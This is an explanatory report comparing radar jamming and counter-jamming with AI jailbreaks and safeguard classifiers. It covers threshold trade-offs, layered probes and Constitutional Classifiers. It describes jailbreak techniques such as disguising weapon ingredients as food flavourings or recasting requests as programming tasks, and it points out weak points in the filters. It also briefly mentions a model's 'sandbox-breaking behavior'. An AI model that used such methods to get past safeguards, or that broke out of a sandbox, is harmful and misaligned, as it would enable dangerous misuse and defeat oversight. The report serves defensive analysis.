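# What electronic warfare teaches about the contest between AI jailbreaks and safeguards

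## Why radar jamming is compared with AI jailbreaks

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to detect, deceive or disrupt an enemy, and protection against an enemy's use of it. It became a large part of air and sea fighting in the Second World War, once radar could find aircraft at night and through cloud. The Allied and Axis powers spent much of the war disrupting each other's radar and restoring their own. The contest over AI jailbreaks is much newer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the technical measures that stop the model from giving dangerous help. In both contests, one side runs a system that has to pick out a few dangerous things from many harmless ones, while the other keeps changing what the system receives.

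The contest between jailbreaks and safeguards matters more as AI models grow more capable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

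### Radar, jamming and chaff

A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy. An aircraft in the beam reflects a little of each pulse, and the receiver picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance, at about 150 metres for each millionth of a second, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Hills, rain clouds and the sea also return echoes, and the receiver adds electrical noise, so a person or computer has to decide how strong a signal must be before it counts as an aircraft. In the war, a crew member at a screen made this decision, and today a computer usually does. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more real aircraft to be missed.

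An electronic countermeasure (ECM) is anything that stops a radar or radio system from working properly. IEEE's reference page *Radar countermeasures* describes noise jamming, deception jamming and chaff. A noise jammer is a transmitter that floods the receiver with interference until the echoes fall below the detection threshold. Its operator can put all the power on one frequency, if he knows which one the radar uses, or spread it thinly over many. Deception jamming adds false echoes. A modern jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies, so the radar shows an aircraft at the wrong distance or speed. Chaff, which needs no transmitter, consists of strips of metal or metal-coated fibre cut to about half the radar's wavelength. An aircraft drops bundles of it to fill the screen with false echoes. In the Second World War the British called it Window, and a cloud of it could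 show on radar for twenty or thirty minutes as it fell.

An electronic counter-countermeasure (ECCM) is a change to a radar or radio system that lets it work despite a countermeasure. (The current term, according to IEEE, is "electronic protection".) The simplest example is moving the radar to a frequency that the jammer does not cover. Some modern radars change frequency from pulse to pulse, so the jammer has to follow each change or spread its power over more frequencies. If the crew counts as part of the system, some useful changes, such as training, need no new equipment. In February 1942, two German battleships ran through the English Channel under cover of jamming, and the somewhat panicked radar operators ashore failed to track them. Properly trained operators later found it fairly easy to read their displays despite that kind of jamming.

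### Refusals, classifiers and jailbreaks

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Some of what the model has learned is dangerous, so the developer trains it further, on sample conversations and graded answers, until it declines requests for help with, say, making a nerve agent. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, not a rule written in code, so the model can still answer a harmful request that is unlike anything in its training.

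Developers of the strongest models therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests, answers or a model's internal signals and block those they judge harmful. Developers must decide where to set a classifier's threshold, as radar crews do with their detectors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company chose for Fable 5, which it first released to the public in June 2026. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A larger margin causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked, equivalent to false targets reported by a radar.

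The threshold changes over time. Anthropic has since updated Fable 5's biology classifier so that it triggers on many fewer harmless requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a successor, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1 did. When Fable 5.2 does block a cybersecurity or biology request, a different Claude model answers the user. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks alone can't confirm this, because a more accurate classifier and a more permissive one would both block fewer requests.

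Other layers work after the model has replied. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Fable 5 assess each conversation right after replying. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Radar engineers also state performance as a chance of detection at a given rate of false alarms, because either number means little alone. Even a 1% rate produces ten thousand mistaken flags for every million harmless conversations.

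A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single specific behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each of which can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale on which even a clever jailbreak has no severity if it gives an attacker no more than existing tools would. The company also writes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

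With both vocabularies in place, the comparison looks like this:

| In radar | In AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver and its crew | Classifier | An echo is a physical quantity; a classifier has to judge meaning, and the same words can come from a criminal or a security engineer |
| Jammer | Jailbreaker | A jammer overpowers the receiver from outside; a jailbreaker types into the ordinary input box |
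| False alarm | Wrongly blocked request | The radar's owner bears the cost of a false alarm; a paying customer bears the cost of a wrong block |
| New radar frequency | Retrained classifier | A frequency change defeats any jammer that cannot reach the new band; retraining may stop one trick and leave its close relatives working |

### Detecting side and evading side

"Offence" and "defence" are poor names for the two sides. A bomber on the attack carries a jammer to protect itself, and IEEE classes jamming as "electronic attack" while listing self-protection pods for combat aircraft among its applications. The same problem arises in AI with penetration testing, in which a security team breaks into a system with the owner's permission. This is routine defensive work, but Anthropic has Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to stop attackers, block it until the company has better ways to limit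 access to people it knows to be legitimate.

For clarity, this report names the two sides by what they do. The detecting side is the radar crew looking for bombers or the AI developer looking for dangerous requests. The evading side is the jammer or jailbreaker trying to get past them. The names don't imply that either side started the fight or deserves to win.

### RAND's case for speed

The comparison has an explicit precedent, although it concerned military AI and not chatbots. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, asked on behalf of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, how easily an enemy could hide from the Defense Department's AI. They finished the research in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In their scenario a side called Blue searches for a valuable object belonging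 to Red, using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals, and AI systems sift the results. Red can conceal the object, which means causing false negatives, or put out decoys, which means causing false positives until Blue's human reviewers have no time for anything else. The study tested only concealment. (Researchers call Red's tricks "adversarial attacks", even though Blue is the one doing the hunting.)

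Citing *Instruments of Darkness*, Alfred Price's history of the radar war in the Second World War, Zhang and colleagues at RAND stressed the importance of how quickly a side noticed that the enemy had beaten one of its devices, withdrew the device, and issued another. They reasoned that no system is invulnerable, so both sides will fail, probably often, and whichever side reacts faster gains the advantage.

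They then fitted the lesson to the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of combat decisions by the American air force strategist John Boyd, and gave each stage a rough timescale:

| Stage | What Blue does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Detects the threat to its AI | "Highly variable": depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, or statistical alerts |
| Decide | Develops patches, countermeasures and new tactics | Days to weeks |
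| Act | Deploys the changes and trains people | Hours for software, weeks for personnel |

Adaptation time is roughly the sum of these stages, from an opponent's first use of a new method to a working answer in service. Only the first stage has no number, and it can be much longer than the others. If a trick works unnoticed for six months and the patch then takes two weeks, halving the patching time saves only a week. The RAND team warned that Blue is at a disadvantage against concealment because successful concealment leaves nothing to notice.

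They thought the repair itself was easy, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained a model to find and identify vehicles in radar images, and it scored 57 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. Then, to help the vehicles evade detection, they added to each one the simulated echo of a small metal reflector, which is loosely related to chaff. The score dropped to 32. One round of retraining on images with reflectors brought it back up to 56. Results like this support their claim that an adversarial attack works only once if Blue discovers it.

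That claim covers only retraining against a specific example. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more pessimistic about machine learning in general. It says developers often cannot patch weaknesses in these systems as they would patch ordinary software, and the weaknesses persist. Anthropic similarly considers jailbreaks harder to find and fix than software flaws. These views are compatible with the earlier claim if retraining blocks one trick but not others of the same kind. In that case, much depends on how easily the evading side can produce another.

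The next trick was hard for RAND's Red to carry out. In digital tests, patterns that looked printed cut the detection of vehicles to nearly zero. On a real Jeep filmed from a drone, the patterns stopped working above about 100 feet, and at realistic distances Red would have needed patches the size of football fields. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise warns that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real conditions. A jailbreaker doesn't face this obstacle, because the model receives text exactly as the user wrote it. The RAND scenario ruled out this kind of direct digital access because Red would have had to break into Blue's network to get it.

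The two contests also differ in which side benefits from repetition. The RAND team calculated that even if a patch fooled Blue's AI in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames a second the system would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds, enough to track it. (This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which favors Blue.) In that case the detecting side gets repeated looks, whereas with a chatbot the evading side gets repeated tries, at least until someone closes the account, and may need only one success.

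### The case for lasting advantage

The rival answer is that speed matters less than structural advantage. This is an edge in physics, cost, access or design that lasts through the opponent's next few moves. On this view, a side with a large enough edge can be slow without losing it, while a side without one will have to keep making fixes for as long as the contest lasts.

Zhang and colleagues' work also lends some support to this view. Their retrained model could detect the vehicle despite a small reflector, but they expected that a large enough reflector, or several together, would hide it completely, and retraining cannot recover what the image does not contain. They also advised Blue to make evasion "extremely costly", partly by combining several sensors and partly by withholding details of its models, and they measured how useful those details were to Red. They also considered keeping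 spare models in reserve, but this reduced accuracy. They wrote that Red is unlikely to keep repainting a patch as big as a football field if Blue can spot each one within a few days. A paragraph of text takes far less effort to replace, so spotting it within a few days would be a much weaker deterrent.

The cost of jailbreaking a chatbot already varies widely between models. The research group FAR.AI put four leading models through the same test and published the results in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test.

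Developers combine the two answers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, describes a strategy of making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and of monitoring closely enough to detect and shut down the successful ones quickly. That is sensible, but it leaves open which half prevents more harm. A developer has limited staff and can annoy only so many customers, so it needs to know which half to work on next.

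The history of radar jamming is useful here because it is long and historians can date many of the moves in it. It also suggests reasons other than speed and cost why one side wins. A side may win because it knows the opponent's equipment, holds back a new method until the right moment, or changes the contest so that the old trick no longer matters. The question is which of these factors decided the radar contests, under what conditions, and whether the same conditions hold when safeguards try to detect jailbreaks in text.

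## How jamming hides an aircraft and how radar sees through it

Noise jamming hides an aircraft as long as the jamming that reaches the radar's receiver is much stronger than the aircraft's echo. As the aircraft flies closer to the radar, the echo eventually becomes strong enough for the radar to detect. A short calculation gives the distance at which this happens and shows why some changes to a radar or a jammer matter far more than others.

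### The jamming equation

Suppose an aircraft carries its own jammer and flies at a distance $R$ from the radar. The radar transmits a power $P_t$ through an antenna with gain $G_t$. (Gain is how many times stronger the signal is in the antenna's main direction than it would be if the antenna radiated equally all round.) By the time the pulse reaches the aircraft, it has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi R^2$. The aircraft reflects part of it, and engineers express how much as a radar cross-section $\sigma$, in square metres. The echo then spreads over a second sphere of the same size on its way back. Its strength at the radar, in watts per square metre, is

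$$S = \frac{P_t G_t \sigma}{(4\pi R^2)^2}$$

The jammer transmits a power $P_j$ through an antenna with gain $G_j$, and its signal only has to travel one way:

$$J = \frac{P_j G_j}{4\pi R^2}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the jam-to-signal ratio:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{4\pi R^2 P_j G_j}{P_t G_t \sigma}$$

The radar echo weakens with the fourth power of range, while the jamming weakens only with the square. If the aircraft doubles its distance from the radar, the echo drops to a sixteenth of its strength and the jamming to a quarter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countermeasures*, a chapter from a US Navy textbook, calls the jammer's advantage "leverage".

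A radar's receiver accepts only a band of frequencies, of width $B_r$. If the jammer spreads its power over a wider band, of width $B_j$, only the fraction $B_r/B_j$ enters the receiver, so the $J/S$ given by the equation must be multiplied by that fraction. In the same Navy chapter's example, a 1,000-watt jammer delivers 100 watts per megahertz over a band of 10 MHz but only 10 watts per megahertz over 100 MHz.

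The burn-through range is the distance inside which the echo becomes strong enough to be seen through the jamming. Let $k$ be the highest $J/S$ at which the radar can still detect the aircraft. Solving for distance gives

$$R_b = \sqrt{\frac{k\,P_t G_t \sigma}{4\pi P_j G_j}\cdot\frac{B_j}{B_r}}$$

### A worked example

Take a radar with a 100 kW transmitter and an antenna gain of 1,000, looking for an aircraft with a cross-section of 10 m². The jammer radiates 100 W effective, meaning that $P_j G_j$ is 100 W, and all of it falls within the radar's band. Assume the radar can detect the aircraft once the echo equals the jamming, so $k = 1$. Then

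$$R_b = \sqrt{\frac{10^5 \times 10^3 \times 10}{4\pi \times 100}} \approx 890 \text{ m}$$

Although the radar's transmitter is a thousand times as powerful as the jammer, at 50 km the jamming is about 3,000 times as strong as the echo. The radar doesn't detect the aircraft until it is almost overhead.

Now suppose the radar hops at random over a band 100 times as wide as its own signal, and the jammer, unable to follow, has to cover the whole band. Suppose the radar then also processes its echoes to strengthen them by a factor of 100 relative to noise. The last column shows how much the evading side would have to radiate to regain its original protection.

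| Radar | Burn-through range | Jammer power for a burn-through range of 0.9 km |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency | 0.9 km | 100 W |
| Hops over 100 times its bandwidth | 8.9 km | 10 kW |
| Hops, with a processing gain of 100 | 89 km | 1 MW |

Increasing the jammer's power helps much less. Burn-through range depends on the square root of power, so doubling the jammer's power cuts the range only by a factor of 1.4, and halving the range takes four times the power. Likewise, doubling the radar's power extends the range only by a factor of 1.4. Clever ways of using power have mattered so much in this contest because neither side gains much from a modest increase.

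The figure of 89 km is generous to the radar. It assumes that the jammer sends plain noise, and that the radar could detect the aircraft at that distance with no jamming at all. The value of $k$ also varies. The US Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, a course reading, says a modern radar that processes its pulses together can tolerate jamming about ten times as strong as the echo. That would move the first burn-through range from 0.9 to 2.8 km. (It is itself a result of processing, so it shouldn't be multiplied into the third row as well.)

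The aircraft's cross-section is even less certain. It can vary by a factor of 1,000 with the radar's viewing angle, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and that changes the burn-through range by a factor of about 32. A smaller cross-section helps the jammer at every distance, so stealth and jamming reinforce each other.

### Noise and frequency hopping

A spot jammer puts all its power into a narrow band around one radar's frequency, which keeps $B_r/B_j$ close to 1. It needs a receiver to find that frequency, and it can jam only one frequency at a time. Air defences can exploit this by running their radars on widely different bands, so that a raid needs a separate spot jammer for each and its aircraft run out of space and weight capacity. A barrage jammer covers the whole band at once, but less of its power falls within each radar's bandwidth. A sweep jammer moves a narrow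 band of noise back and forth, so each radar gets the full power but only part of the time.

An experienced operator can track an aircraft through short gaps in the jamming. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), which reprints a US Air Force training pamphlet, describes how fast sweeping partly fills these gaps. A strong burst leaves the receiver's amplifiers ringing for a moment, like a struck tuning fork. If the sweep is fast enough, the next burst arrives before the ringing stops.

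An aircraft that jams with noise needs a heavy transmitter with high average power, because it has to transmit continuously, while the radar transmits in short pulses. The jamming also reveals the aircraft's direction, because it appears on the radar screen as a bright line pointing at the jammer. The radar crew can't read the aircraft's distance, but according to the pamphlet, the direction alone is enough to guide a missile. Some missiles can also home on the jamming itself.

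Noise can also make a radar miss aircraft by raising its detection threshold. With a fixed threshold, an automatic radar would report peaks of noise as aircraft and soon overload its computer. Designers therefore let the threshold rise with the noise, which keeps the false-alarm rate constant. The Navy chapter points out that this does not make the radar immune to jamming, because severe jamming could raise the threshold so far that it has the same effect as switching off the receiver. Because the false-alarm rate stays constant, it may not reveal that the radar has stopped detecting aircraft.

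Frequency agility, the ability to change frequency quickly, makes the jammer spread its power over a wider bandwidth $B_j$, but it requires a more complicated transmitter. A radar with two transmitters can also send on two frequencies at once, so the jammer must divide its power or guess which signal matters more.

A modern jammer can find a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, far less than the length of a typical pulse, according to *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026). A delay of 50 nanoseconds corresponds to only 7.5 metres of range, so the jamming appears at nearly the same range as the echo. Changing frequency between pulses is then too slow, so some radars divide each pulse into several subpulses and change frequency between those. In one simulated pulse with four subpulses, the jammer matched the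 radar's frequency on the first and third and missed the other two.

Liu and colleagues also had the radar learn from the exchange. After each pulse, it measures how well the combination of frequencies it used came through and adjusts the odds of choosing that combination again. It can't observe how other combinations would have done, so their algorithm estimates those results using information about the jammer. They proved that the total shortfall against the best fixed mix of frequencies, chosen with hindsight, grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulses, so the average shortfall per pulse shrinks towards zero. A second algorithm learns more efficiently when the jammer's choices depend on recent history. In simulations, both did better than standard learning methods. A jammer could remove most of the second algorithm's advantage by choosing at random, but it would then match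 fewer of the radar's frequency hops.

### Chaff and Doppler filtering

Chaff avoids the power problem because it only reflects the radar's own signal. The strips are about half the radar's wavelength, so for a 10 GHz radar, which has a wavelength of 3 cm, they are about 1.5 cm long. Roughly 45 grams of them produce an echo as large as a heavy bomber's, according to the Navy chapter. A few aircraft can lay a corridor of chaff for a whole raid to fly through.

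The length of the strips determines which radar frequency they work against, so the detecting side could respond by switching to another band. The evading side can easily counter this by packing strips of several lengths into one bundle. Goebel (2024), in *Modern Electronic Countermeasures*, reports that the latest dispensers cut the fibres in flight to match the radar.

Speed is harder to imitate. An object approaching the radar at speed $v$ raises the frequency of the echo by $2v/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. This change is called the Doppler shift. At 10 GHz, an aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second shifts the echo by about 17 kHz. Chaff slows down almost as soon as it leaves the aircraft, so its shift is close to zero. A radar that rejects echoes with little or no shift therefore filters out chaff as well as hills.

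GlobalSpec's *Introduction to Airborne Radar* notes that chaff can still screen surface targets, which hardly move, and disturb the tracking of an approaching missile. An aircraft flying across the beam has no speed towards the radar, so the filter may discard it along with the chaff. The evading side can also aim a jammer at the chaff cloud, which reflects the jamming towards the missile and draws the missile to the cloud. But this means carrying a transmitter again, which undercuts chaff's main attraction, its low cost.

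To measure a small shift, the filter needs a very stable transmitter. The radar also normally has to hold one frequency for a batch of pulses, so it can't hop freely during that time. A designer who wants protection from both noise and chaff has to compromise.

### Pulse compression and copied pulses

A long pulse carries more energy than a short one of the same peak power, but it measures distance less precisely. A five-microsecond pulse smears each echo over 750 metres. Pulse compression combines the energy of a long pulse with the precision of a short one. The transmitter stretches a short pulse and adds a pattern, often a steady change in frequency, which the receiver uses to compress the echo to the short pulse's length. The USAF pamphlet describes a one-microsecond pulse stretched to five, which makes the echo five times as strong but leaves uncoded jamming unchanged. Stretching a pulse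 a hundredfold could supply the processing gain in the worked example.

A noise jammer would need a hundred times the power to make up for that. A jammer can instead copy the pattern. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, trace how jammers came to do this. In the 1970s, pulse compression and other processing that relied on the signal's exact phase made things difficult for repeater jammers, which could send pulses back but couldn't exploit the processing. Digital radio frequency memory, developed in the 1990s, allowed jammers to exploit it. Modern deception jammers use this memory to record and resend pulses, and the copies are so nearly perfect that the receiver strengthens them as much as it does the real echo.

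In the example, the barrage jammer needs 100 W to equal the echo at 89 km. A jammer that answers each pulse with an exact copy needs only 0.01 W of effective power while the pulse lasts, because it loses nothing to bandwidth or processing. The comparison slightly favors the copy, because a false echo appears beside the real one and doesn't hide anything. But a false echo only has to cross the detection threshold, and a jammer can send dozens. They clutter the screen, take up computing time and leave the crew to work out which echo is the bomber.

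To copy radar pulses, the evading side needs a sensitive receiver, a large memory and very fast digital processing rather than high power. The detecting side can make this harder by changing the pattern from pulse to pulse, so that a stored copy of the last pulse is useless against the next. Copies also contain small errors in timing and phase that a good receiver may recognise.

### Stealing the range gate

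False targets confuse a searching radar, but breaking the lock of a radar already tracking an aircraft takes a different technique. A tracking radar ignores everything outside a narrow slice of distance, called the range gate, and keeps the gate centred on the strongest echo inside it.

The US Air Force Academy's *Active Deception* explains how a jammer exploits that rule. The jammer first returns a copy of each pulse with almost no delay, so a stronger copy overlaps the real echo. The receiver lowers its sensitivity to suit the stronger signal, and the gate settles on the copy. The jammer then gradually lengthens the delay. Each extra microsecond moves the apparent target 150 metres further away, and the gate follows. Once the gate is well clear of the aircraft, the jammer switches off, and the radar is left with an empty gate and has to start searching again. The same method works on speed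 if the jammer gradually alters the Doppler shift, and a jammer that shifts range and speed together can beat a radar that checks one against the other.

The best counter is to track the front edge of the echo. A copy can't leave the jammer until the pulse has arrived, so the real echo comes back first, and a gate fixed to its front edge excludes whatever follows. A jammer can get around this if the radar transmits at regular intervals. At 1,000 pulses a second, it can wait 990 microseconds after a pulse arrives, then send a copy that reaches the radar 10 microseconds before the next real echo. This creates a false target 1.5 km closer to the radar than the aircraft.

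Varying the interval between pulses exposes these early copies, because they jump about on the screen while the real target stays put. According to the USAF pamphlet, a radar can't combine fully random intervals with the filter that removes stationary echoes. The Navy chapter contradicts this and lists better performance from that filter among the benefits.

A crew can also switch to manual tracking. An operator watching the screen can see the false echo move away from the real one and keep tracking the aircraft. Manual tracking is less smooth, so shots miss by more, and the jammer still gives the aircraft some protection. The Navy chapter nevertheless calls a skilled operator the most important counter-countermeasure, because automatic equipment handles only the kinds of interference its designers foresaw. That was a fair description of the processors of its day, but it is less accurate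 for a radar that learns as it operates.

### Sidelobes and direction

A jammer can also stand off, outside the range of enemy missiles, while the strike aircraft it protects go in. The jamming then stays equally strong while the aircraft's echoes grow with the inverse fourth power of their distance to the radar, so the radar burns through sooner than it would if the aircraft carried the jammer. Doubling the power of a stand-off jammer reduces the burn-through range by a factor of only about 1.2.

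A stand-off jammer usually enters the radar through its sidelobes, the directions outside the main beam in which every antenna has some sensitivity. According to the pamphlet, the stronger sidelobes are 15 to 30 decibels below the main beam, or roughly 30 to 1,000 times weaker, so the jammer needs more power to make up the difference. If it has enough, the false signals appear wherever the main beam is pointing.

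Sidelobe cancellation adds a second antenna that receives equally from all directions and is slightly more sensitive than the main antenna's strongest sidelobe. A signal that is stronger in the second antenna than in the first must have come from the side, and the receiver subtracts it. A cruder version turns the receiver off for that moment, which works against short pulses but loses real targets as well. With an extra antenna and receiver, the detecting side can force the jammer to use far more power or to move into line with the aircraft it protects, where missiles can reach it. Cancellation doesn't work against a jammer in the main beam.

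Jammers could also falsify the direction a radar measured. Older tracking radars swung their beam in a small circle around the aircraft. If the aircraft was off centre, the echo rose and fell once per circle, and the timing showed which way to turn the antenna. The aircraft's receiver could pick up the same rhythm, and its jammer could send strong pulses when the beam was weak and weak pulses when it was strong, which turned the antenna the wrong way. Designers responded by transmitting a steady beam and scanning only on reception. The aircraft could no longer detect the rhythm, so jamming meant trying different rhythms and checking whether the radar lost its lock.

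Monopulse tracking doesn't depend on the rhythm. The antenna receives each pulse through several beams at once and compares them, so a single pulse gives the direction, and changes in strength from one pulse to the next don't matter. A lone noise jammer only gives the radar a stronger signal to follow. To mislead it, the evading side generally needs signals from two separate places. An aircraft can link transmitters on its two wingtips so that their signals combine into a false direction, or it can tow a decoy on a cable, as American aircraft did over Kosovo in 1999. Both methods require extra equipment, and the wingtip method also requires good intelligence, because the evading side can't learn how a monopulse radar tracks from its transmissions.

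### Which advantages last

A jammer has an advantage over a radar that depends on echoes because the radar's signal has to travel to the aircraft and back, while the jamming travels only one way. The same physics causes burn-through, when the aircraft is close enough for its echo to overcome the jamming. Quadrupling the jammer's power only halves the range at which this happens. Weight limits on aircraft are almost as firm a constraint and favour radars on the ground, though this advantage disappears when both sides are on ships. None of these advantages depends on secrecy. A chatbot has no equivalent of range ($R$), so they can't simply carry over to jailbreaks.

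Pulse compression and the circling beam were designs an opponent could study, so each gave the radar an edge only until someone built a jammer that recorded the pulse's pattern or followed the beam's rhythm. According to the Navy chapter, any countermeasure is superior for only a limited period, which fits the designs on both sides much better than it fits the $R^2$ term. Calatrava and colleagues make a similar distinction within deception. Range-gate stealing has gone from crude copies to exact ones to computer-optimised ones, but it still relies on the radar following the wrong echo.

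Some of radar's advantages over jamming are only partial. Chaff always slows down, so a radar can filter it out by its Doppler shift, but the same filter doesn't stop an electronic copy of the echo, which can carry any Doppler shift. Tracking the front edge of an echo works against copies because a jammer can't copy a pulse before receiving it. This fails if the jammer can predict the radar's next pulse.

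When a radar hops randomly between frequencies, an opponent may know the band, the number of channels and the hopping rate and still not know the next frequency. The jammer therefore has to spread its power across the band or react before the pulse ends. Jammers that react in tens of nanoseconds have reduced the radar's advantage without predicting the next frequency. In the worked example, hopping and processing together multiply the power a noise jammer needs by 10,000, but a jammer fast enough to copy each pulse as it arrives needs none of that extra power.

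## How AI filters work and what it costs to get past them

A chatbot's filters have a detection threshold, and its setting matters as much as it does for a radar, though the filters have no burn-through range. Much of the public detail is about the filters Anthropic runs on its Claude models.

### One request through the layers

Someone who wants help making a chemical weapon might disguise the request by calling the dangerous ingredients food flavourings. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers got past an earlier filter with this kind of substitution. The disguised request first has to get past the model's training to refuse. If it does, the model begins to write an answer.

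As it writes, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on harmful and harmless examples. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the exchange. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic also considers it harder to evade than a filter that examines text, because an attacker chooses the words but has much less control over the activations.

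A flagged exchange goes to a stronger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This exposes the flavouring trick, since the answer looks harmless until the classifier compares it with the request. The United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges and counts for 55% of the final score, with the classifier supplying the rest. The system refuses about 0.05% of harmless queries, so the classifier must clear nearly everything the probe flags.

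This arrangement saves a lot of computing. A classifier that adds 23.7% to the computing required when it reads every exchange would add only about 1.3% if it read 5.5% of them. But it also creates a weak point, because an exchange that the probe passes never reaches the stronger classifier. The developer therefore has to set the probe's threshold low and accept many false flags, which use some computing but don't bother the customer. OpenAI also starts with a fast filter, which only decides whether the content is about biology, according to OpenAI's description quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper on Anthropic's system.

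If the combined score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange. On Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. A false alarm is therefore less annoying than it would be with a flat refusal, so the developer can tolerate more of them. A later review, such as Fable 5's self-assessment after replying, can't undo an answer, but it can lead the developer to close the user's account.

One working layer can hide a fault in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model with its biology classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused test requests for help with evading screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested without classifiers. Variants with full safeguards refused every request, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the fault. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even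 without the classifiers.

Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published jailbreak methods against older models protected by various filters. One method rewrites a request as a programming task. Against a small Llama model, 76% of these attacks got past OpenAI's moderation filter and 20% got past Meta's Llama Guard, but none got past two filters built to recognise jailbreaks. Nearly every method they tried was detectable by at least one filter. But running every filter at once would also combine their false alarms, and Xin and colleagues concluded that the filters still needed a better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

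### Thresholds and the safety margin

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a classifier's scores average 0 for harmless requests and 4 for openly harmful ones. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A jailbreak disguises harmful requests so that their scores average only 2.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Openly harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
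|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.13% | 16% |

In these terms, Anthropic widens its safety margin by lowering the threshold. For openly harmful requests, going from 2 to 1 hardly seems worth the trouble it causes customers. Most of the benefit is in the last column, because a disguised request now has to look clearly safe, not just borderline.

A better classifier puts more distance between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. If openly harmful requests scored 5 on average, a threshold of 3 would miss 2.3% of them and still block only 0.13% of harmless ones. Radar engineers get a similar improvement by combining several pulses, which strengthens the echo relative to the noise.

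The disguise in this example is closer to stealth than to jamming, because the jailbreaker makes a harmful request look more like ordinary traffic instead of raising the background noise as a jammer does. As a result, the developer can directly measure only one of the classifier's two kinds of error. Ordinary traffic shows how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, but a successful jailbreak may leave no sign that the classifier missed anything. The developer has to estimate the miss rate from tests, and the estimates apply only to the attacks that the testers tried.

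Because dangerous exchanges are rare, most of what even a good filter blocks is harmless. If ten exchanges in a million were dangerous, a filter that caught all ten and had a false-positive rate of 0.05% would also block about 500 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training begins with a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers. Engineers then translate some samples into other languages, rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new kind of attack, they can change the rules and generate new samples.

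The first generation had separate classifiers for requests and answers. According to the original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the answer classifier checked the text as it appeared, while the request classifier could catch attempts to get around the answer classifier. The second generation replaced them with the probe and the classifier that reads both the request and the answer.

| | First generation | Second generation |
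|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless queries refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Result against attacks | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts |

The results in the last row measure different things. The 4.4% comes from 10,000 machine-written prompts, many of them based on attacks known to work well. The single flaw comes from about 1,700 hours of work by red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. Many of their attempts were presumably failures on the way to something better, so dividing one number by the other would exaggerate the improvement. Human testing of the new classifier on its own gives a better comparison. Reading both sides of the exchange cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it also increased computing by 50%, so Anthropic put a filter that needs less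 computing in front.

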